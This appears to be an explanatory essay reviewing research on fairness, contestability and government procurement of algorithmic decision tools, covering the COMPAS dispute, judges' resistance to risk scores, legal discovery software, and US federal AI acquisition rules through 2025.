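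Mulligan and colleagues quote several of Christin's interviews. A senior judge told her, "I don't look at the numbers." The judge said that the same defendant could get different decisions from two courts, or from the same judge two weeks apart, and thought that this was justice. Legislators had turned to risk scores partly to stop that kind of inconsistency. Probation officers resisted more quietly, by adjusting the information they entered until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant should have. Christin calls this "criteria tinkering".

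People disagreed partly because the tools were opaque. A former prosecutor distrusted them because he didn't know how officials carried out the tests, under what conditions, or with what data. Other legal professionals saw no point in following a model they couldn't examine when they could rely on their own judgement.

Later research suggests these were not isolated cases. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored its recommendations. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers, as well as judges, could override the tools. One Virginia judge surveyed for *Judging Risk* compared using the state's risk worksheet to consulting psychics, but a strong majority of the judges surveyed wanted sentencing to take the risk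 of reoffending into account.

Judges may follow risk scores in some places and ignore them in others, which can create a disparity that a test of the scores alone would not reveal. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a study of Kentucky by Megan Stevenson. After the state introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, although the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. Within a single county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both races.

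Resistance can also make decisions harder to check. Brayne and Christin, who studied police and courts, argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. For example, when a probation officer changes an input, the judge sees only a score. There are sometimes good reasons to depart from a score, such as a defendant's youth, and when someone overrides it openly, others can ask for those reasons.

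These findings matter beyond COMPAS because most American courts now use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

### Does the analytic help?

Mulligan and colleagues developed the analytic by collecting uses of "fair" from their own fields, which included law, statistics and computer science. They followed the references into philosophy, then discussed and revised their categories as a group. This is a sensible way to identify the meanings of a word, though they say their list is incomplete. The process provides no evidence that the questions help anyone else.

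The COMPAS example is weak evidence too, because mathematicians had already explained, without the analytic, why the two standards conflict. The analytic usefully puts that conflict alongside disagreements about judges, hearings and policing, but ProPublica and Northpointe could have answered every question in the table and still disagreed.

The authors expected the analytic to be most useful early in a project. California had just funded trials of risk assessment tools in 16 counties, and one author hoped to use the analytic to influence their design and evaluation, then report on the experience. The trials were meant to prepare for a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment, but voters rejected the law in 2020. A better test would give the questions to some design teams and not to others, then see whether the first group noticed conflicts sooner or built something different.

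Narayanan's essay also suggests a reason the questions might not work well at the start of a project. He draws on a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract. They learn how much safety they would give up for freedom, for example, only by choosing between actual policies. If Lindblom was right, a county official asked what fairness is for will probably give a vague answer. It might be better to show the official two versions of a tool and how many people each would wrongly detain. The analytic could still help explain the choice, and it is intended for use throughout a project.

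### Is fairness the wrong question?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the work as an "exercise in disillusionment". He makes the more basic objection that treating fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm is a category error, because what happens to people depends on the whole organisation that uses it.

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do. Some philosophers think this is wrong because it fails to treat defendants as responsible for their choices, and equal error rates would not answer that objection. Narayanan also cites a survey by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, which asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered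 even short jail stays so harmful that the researchers concluded no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain. If they are right, the detentions at issue in the COMPAS dispute should not have happened, however they were distributed by race.

Hiring software raises a similar problem. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product can predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background of the same video. Such a tool could treat men and women equally and still be useless. Employers also use these tools mostly for lower-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work. The usual fairness tests don't detect this pattern because each test covers only one system.

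Much of this criticism applies more to statistical definitions than to *This Thing Called Fairness*, which already warned against judging a tool in isolation. Most of Narayanan's examples could fit into its six dimensions. But if "fairness" covers whether a tool works and whether the state should detain people at all, it is unclear what the word adds. Narayanan also thinks that scholars cannot settle some of these questions. In 2016, an investigation found that black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in areas with Amazon's free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that democratic politics should decide how far the company should go to make up for a history of segregation.

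Burrell came to doubt the focus on fairness for a different reason. Her article "Automated decision-making as domination" appeared in 2024, after she had left Berkeley, but she had presented an early version shortly before the pandemic, while she was still co-directing AFOG. In an interview about the article, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that people who discussed algorithmic fairness usually meant giving everyone a fair portion of some resource. She was more alarmed that automated decisions were replacing human self-determination. Her remedies included involving the people affected in the design, letting them send feedback directly through the technology, and banning automated decisions in some cases.

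This develops a worry from her 2018 workshop report that when some people choose the right definition of fairness, everyone else is left waiting for the result. The worry applies more easily to some decisions than to others. Defendants do not control bail decisions even when a judge decides without software. But they can lose the chance to argue their case when the decision is automated, and lawyers would already call that unfair.

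Statistical tests are still worth running despite both criticisms. Mulligan and colleagues treat them as ways to detect particular kinds of unfairness, and say that passing them does not make a system fair. Narayanan takes much the same view in his textbook, and he acknowledges some successes. Amazon abandoned a program for screening CVs after finding gender bias in it, and British police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. He thinks such cases are rare and depend on public pressure. But that pressure needs evidence, which individuals can seldom supply. A defendant in group A may be able to challenge her own score, but she cannot tell from her own file that wrong flags are three times as common in her group.

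## How can people challenge the systems that governments and professionals use?

Someone who disagrees with an automated decision usually has to object afterwards, by appealing or going to court. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) propose building the chance to object into the software. They call this contestability, meaning that people can question, challenge and change how a system decides. Their chapter is about professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use a program's predictions but remain responsible for what they do with them. Mulligan and Kluttz helped to run AFOG.

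### Arguing with the software

Contestability involves more than transparency or explanation. Transparency means disclosing information about a system, such as whether it exists, what rules it follows and what data it holds on someone. American law already requires some transparency. Since 1974, for example, federal agencies have had to announce new databases of personal records.

An explanation gives the reasons for a particular result. Suppose a program uses 500 pieces of information to rate a patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high. If it rates her as high-risk, her doctor would learn almost nothing from a list of all 500. A good explanation would include only the few that put her in the high group instead of the medium one. But the doctor would still have no way to flag anything the program had missed.

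With a contestable program, the doctor could change an entry and see whether the rating changed. He could see where the program draws the line between medium and high, and move it if it didn't suit his patients. He could also record his disagreement so that the program or its developers could learn from it. A lawyer could do much the same with software that picks out documents relevant to a lawsuit, such as finding out why it rejected an email and correcting it. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli's 2019 draft of *Shaping Our Tools* concentrated on doctors, while the published chapter has more about lawyers.

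Some components of contestable systems already exist. Google's What-If Tool, for example, lets people alter data and see how a model's predictions change. But Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design a research agenda rather than a set of settled techniques, and they report no trial of a complete system. They also note that studies disagree about whether explanations lead to better decisions. Until someone tests contestability, its effect on decisions is also uncertain.

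Contestable software also mainly helps the professional who uses it. A patient or defendant benefits only if that professional takes up her case, so she may still need the appeal to a human that Burrell recommended in 2018.

### Lawyers who don't ask

The proposal depends on professionals who want to question their software, but a later Berkeley study found few who did. Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Who needs imagination*, studied the software that lawyers use for "discovery", the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from these examples to sort the rest. The researchers interviewed 20 legal professionals who designed, used or bought such software, and watched 15 hours of training videos.

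The interviewees knew little about how the software worked, and most didn't want to know more. A senior partner said of colleagues, "They're just like, oh, it's AI. It's magic." About three quarters of the leading vendor's main training video covered how to navigate the screen.

Lurie and Mulligan suggest several reasons. Lawyers leave the technical side to a new class of specialists, many of whom work for the vendors. One consultant said that the accuracy measures in the two sides' agreements almost never survived basic scrutiny, and that nobody in the courtroom seemed to realise this. Clients also want to save money, and a 2012 RAND Corporation study found that the software could cut discovery costs by up to 70 per cent. Some clients pay the vendor directly and tell their lawyers which product to use.

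The rules of litigation also protect lawyers from the software's most visible mistakes. The two sides usually agree that either can take back a confidential legal document it hands over by accident. If one side fails to hand over a relevant document, the other may never notice. Interviewees were generally unconcerned about missed documents, and when they checked the software's work, they looked almost entirely at documents it had marked as relevant. Their opponents have more reason to look for missing documents, but a federal judge wrote in 2017 that courts should not let one side investigate how the other trained its software without good cause, such as signs of gross negligence.

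These lawyers already had some of what contestable design is meant to provide. They chose the training examples, could see the prediction for every document and could experiment with both. Lurie and Mulligan think this control may have made the lawyers less curious by giving them the impression that they understood the software.

Twenty interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and the study did not measure whether the software missed more than human readers would. But many of the interviewees were known as leaders in using these tools, so ordinary users are unlikely to be more inquisitive. The judges in Christin's fieldwork distrusted their software, but they didn't examine it closely either. A rule that let opponents test a sample of the rejected documents would probably change this more than a better screen would.

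### When a purchase makes policy

Government officials may know even less about their software than these lawyers do. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, a Berkeley law professor, blame this partly on procurement, the process governments use to buy goods and services. Procurement rules are meant to secure a good price and fair competition between bidders. They work tolerably for office furniture, but a machine-learning system also contains decisions about how the government will treat people. Mulligan and Bamberger thank AFOG's members for comments, but the argument is their own.

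Their main example is the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged Wisconsin's use of COMPAS in his sentencing. One issue was gender, which Wisconsin courts may not use as a factor in sentencing. The state said it gave men and women the same assessment but compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores, as long as the judges received written warnings about the tool's limits.

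Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The federal government's lawyers conceded that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question", but they advised the Court to turn the case down because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". The Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Mulligan and Bamberger found no record that Wisconsin had discussed gender when it bought the software, and concluded that the state had left the choice about gender to the vendor. If Wisconsin had made the choice itself, it could presumably have explained it in court, though the missing record is not proof. Wisconsin also had not checked whether the tool worked on its own population, although it had been told to in a report.

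Other governments were no better informed. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and details of its development. Some of the others claimed trade secrecy, so a refusal does not always mean the agency lacked the information. But the documents showed that most agencies had no access to the algorithm themselves. Most also had no record of what problem it should solve or how they would measure success.

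### Five choices inside the software

If the agency doesn't decide how a system should work, including what it should optimise, the vendor has to. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture used a program to look for fraud in food stamps, the federal benefit that helps poor people buy food. The program flagged several shops that served East African Muslims, and the department barred the shops from the scheme. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and payments in whole dollars.

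A reporter found innocent explanations. Women often shopped there in groups of two or three, so their payments fell close together. Many had no transport, so they made fewer trips and bought meat for weeks at a time, sometimes a whole goat. They also ordered it by the dollar, not by the pound. The program had looked for behaviour that was unusual among all food-stamp customers, but this behaviour was normal in a small group. Choosing between one model for everybody and separate models for different communities was a policy decision, but nobody had treated it as one.

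Another choice is the target variable, the measurable outcome that a program predicts in place of what officials care about. For example, risk assessment tools predict re-arrest because nobody can observe all reoffending.

Developers also choose a model, which comes with assumptions about how the world works. PredPol, a program that dozens of police departments adopted to predict where crimes would happen, used a formula for earthquakes. This meant treating crimes as if they set off other crimes, the way earthquakes set off aftershocks. But crimes don't necessarily become rarer with time and distance, as aftershocks do, and people report some crimes much less often than others.

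The training data may not represent the people the system will assess. Researchers who reviewed COMPAS for California's prison system found that the data left out eight groups of inmates with potentially greater needs, including those with mental-health classifications.

Finally, somebody decides how staff will use the output. Some jurisdictions may require judges to explain on the record why they departed from a risk score. Disagreeing with the score then takes more work and exposes the judge to blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A busy judge may find it easier to follow the score, even though it is officially only advice.

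### Which choices need public reasons?

Under American law, a court can already set aside a federal agency's policy decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must have examined the relevant evidence and given reasons that connect the evidence to its choice, and it can't invent the reasons later. When agencies buy something, they largely don't have to follow the procedures they use to make policy, such as inviting public comments, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the contract.

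Mulligan and Bamberger want to apply this standard to design choices that make policy. Explaining how the software works would not be enough, because an agency could show exactly how a defendant's answers produced her score and still have no reason for where it set the "high-risk" cut-off.

They draw two tests from earlier cases to identify the choices that need reasoned deliberation. One is whether a choice limits what officials can decide later. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the board had adopted a table that gave a range of months in prison based on the severity of the offence and a score for the prisoner. The board called this a general statement of policy. The court held that the public should have had a chance to comment, because the table would have a large effect on prisoners.

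The other test is whether the agency made a value judgement that neither the law nor the technical facts had settled. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and the agency set the height at eight feet in an internal memo. The court rejected the memo because nobody could derive that number from the word "appropriate".

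The cut-off for labeling a defendant high-risk meets both tests, because it influences later decisions and someone has to decide how many wrong detentions are acceptable to prevent a crime. Software that protects an agency's computers from intruders probably meets neither, so the agency could buy it in the usual way.

The legal argument is plausible, but parts of it are untested. The precedents concern formulas and numbers that agencies adopted themselves, and a court might treat software that an agency bought differently. The precedents also concern federal agencies, and Wisconsin's sentencing courts are neither federal nor agencies, so the standard would not have helped Loomis directly.

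### What agencies could do differently

Few agencies employ people who can justify technical choices. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore recommended a central pool of experts, modelled on two teams from the Obama years. The US Digital Service was based in the White House, and 18F was part of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. Both lent engineers and designers to other agencies and wrote guides for general use.

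With such help, agencies would publish an impact assessment before adopting a system. The assessment would set out the main choices and their likely effects, much as federal agencies have had to do for privacy since 2002. It would give critics specific points to dispute, though it would not dictate the result. Agencies could also let the public try prototypes. For COMPAS, a simulation might let people switch between definitions of fairness and see how the results change.

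None of this works if officials don't disclose which systems they use. New York City set up a task force of officials and outside experts to recommend how to review its automated systems. In April 2019, two members testified that the city had not yet identified any systems to them.

The remaining proposal is contestable design for government, which has three requirements. One is that the software should expose its built-in values. HunchLab, another policing program, does this by asking each community how serious it considers each type of crime. Another is that the software should keep its users engaged. Radiologists who used a program to screen for breast cancer caught many of its false alarms, but they rarely looked closely at the scans it had marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers it had missed. Lawyers who check only the documents marked "relevant" likewise miss any relevant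 ones the software left out. In experiments, people became more attentive when some of the work was occasionally handed back to them.

Third, people must be able to keep arguing about contested values, such as which definition of fairness to use, after the system is running, so designers should avoid fixing those values permanently in the code.

In their article, Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to justify numerical cut-offs publicly, but they also want staff to be able to adjust some of them easily. These aims fit together awkwardly, because public debate about the threshold for a face match will not settle much if every police officer can change it. Publishing a permitted range and recording every change would help, and would also make it harder for officials to adjust a system quietly, as some probation officers did with risk scores.

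### Federal rules since 2024

In January 2025 an executive order turned one of the model institutions, the US Digital Service, into the US DOGE Service, the base for the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. In March the General Services Administration closed the other, 18F.

Federal rules on AI have moved closer to some of the article's proposals. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. In September it added a memorandum on buying AI. The law firm Mintz explained in *OMB Issues Additional Guidance to Federal Agencies on their Acquisition of AI* (2024) that the memorandum covered cooperation between agencies and the risks at each stage of a purchase.

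The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025 but kept part of the approach. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to bring together officials with different kinds of expertise, which will probably include law, privacy and civil rights as well as technology. Early in a purchase, these officials must judge whether the AI is likely to be "high-impact", meaning its output would be the main basis for decisions that seriously affect matters such as people's rights, housing or credit. They should also see it tested in realistic conditions where practicable. The OECD's entry on the memorandum (May 2026) still describes it as current guidance.

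According to the National Law Review, a companion memorandum on the use of AI requires human oversight of high-impact systems and remedies or appeals for the people they affect. Agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year and give public reasons for any exemptions.

Mulligan and Bamberger had asked for mixed expertise and special care with consequential systems, and the new rules provide for both. But the public has little part in the purchase itself, because the teams consist of agency officials and only federal agencies can see the shared collection of contract terms and prices that OMB ordered. Mulligan was working at the White House when the 2024 memoranda came out, but that does not show that she or the article influenced them.

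In July 2025 President Trump openly used procurement to make policy by ordering agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order made a value choice visible, as Mulligan and Bamberger wanted, but without the public deliberation they had in mind.

### Software that nobody bought

Purchasing rules don't cover software that a government gets without buying it. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using prediction software from the company Palantir. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) explain in *Want Accountable AI in Government* that Palantir had donated the software, so the city's usual checks did not apply and important officials did not know about the arrangement.

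The researchers and their colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found several other ways around competitive bidding. Staff can buy cheap tools with a government payment card, get them through a university partnership or use free ones such as ChatGPT. Vendors also add AI features to products a city already has, sometimes without telling anyone. Some cities send all software through a central technology office, while others let each department manage its own.

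Johnson and colleagues say that most AI acquisitions now fall outside the formal process. Nineteen interviews can't establish that proportion, but they show that the gaps exist. Federal rules have gaps too. The 2025 memorandum on buying AI exempts ordinary commercial products with some AI built in, and AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract doesn't require it. A better rule would require review whenever an agency uses a system to make important decisions about people, however it acquired the system.

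### Cost, delay and scarce expertise

The obvious objection is that all this would slow governments down. In a 2025 White House announcement, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Many of the city employees also found competitive bidding cumbersome, which was one reason they avoided it. Adding steps to bidding could therefore lead employees to acquire even more software without it.

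Deliberation can take years, as it did in Pennsylvania. A 2010 law called for a sentencing tool, and the state's sentencing commission did its own research, answered public comments and paid for an outside evaluation. This process produced the 2020 tool, whose recommendations judges overwhelmingly ignored. Supporters of deliberation could reply that a tool bought in a hurry would have faced the same resistance from judges.

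The cost of Mulligan and Bamberger's proposals is harder to assess because they do not estimate it. Their two tests would at least exempt routine software from the full process. Careless purchases are also expensive, but the losses often fall on people outside the government, like the shopkeepers who lost their food-stamp customers.

The most serious constraint is a shortage of expertise. A central team can share its expertise more widely than separate committees could, but an administration can close such a team quickly, as happened to 18F. The system for allocating donated organs may be a more durable model. Its expert committees develop the formulas for the whole country, and it publishes the factors and their weights, so hospitals do not each need their own specialists. It is also based on a 1984 act of Congress, which an agency cannot repeal.
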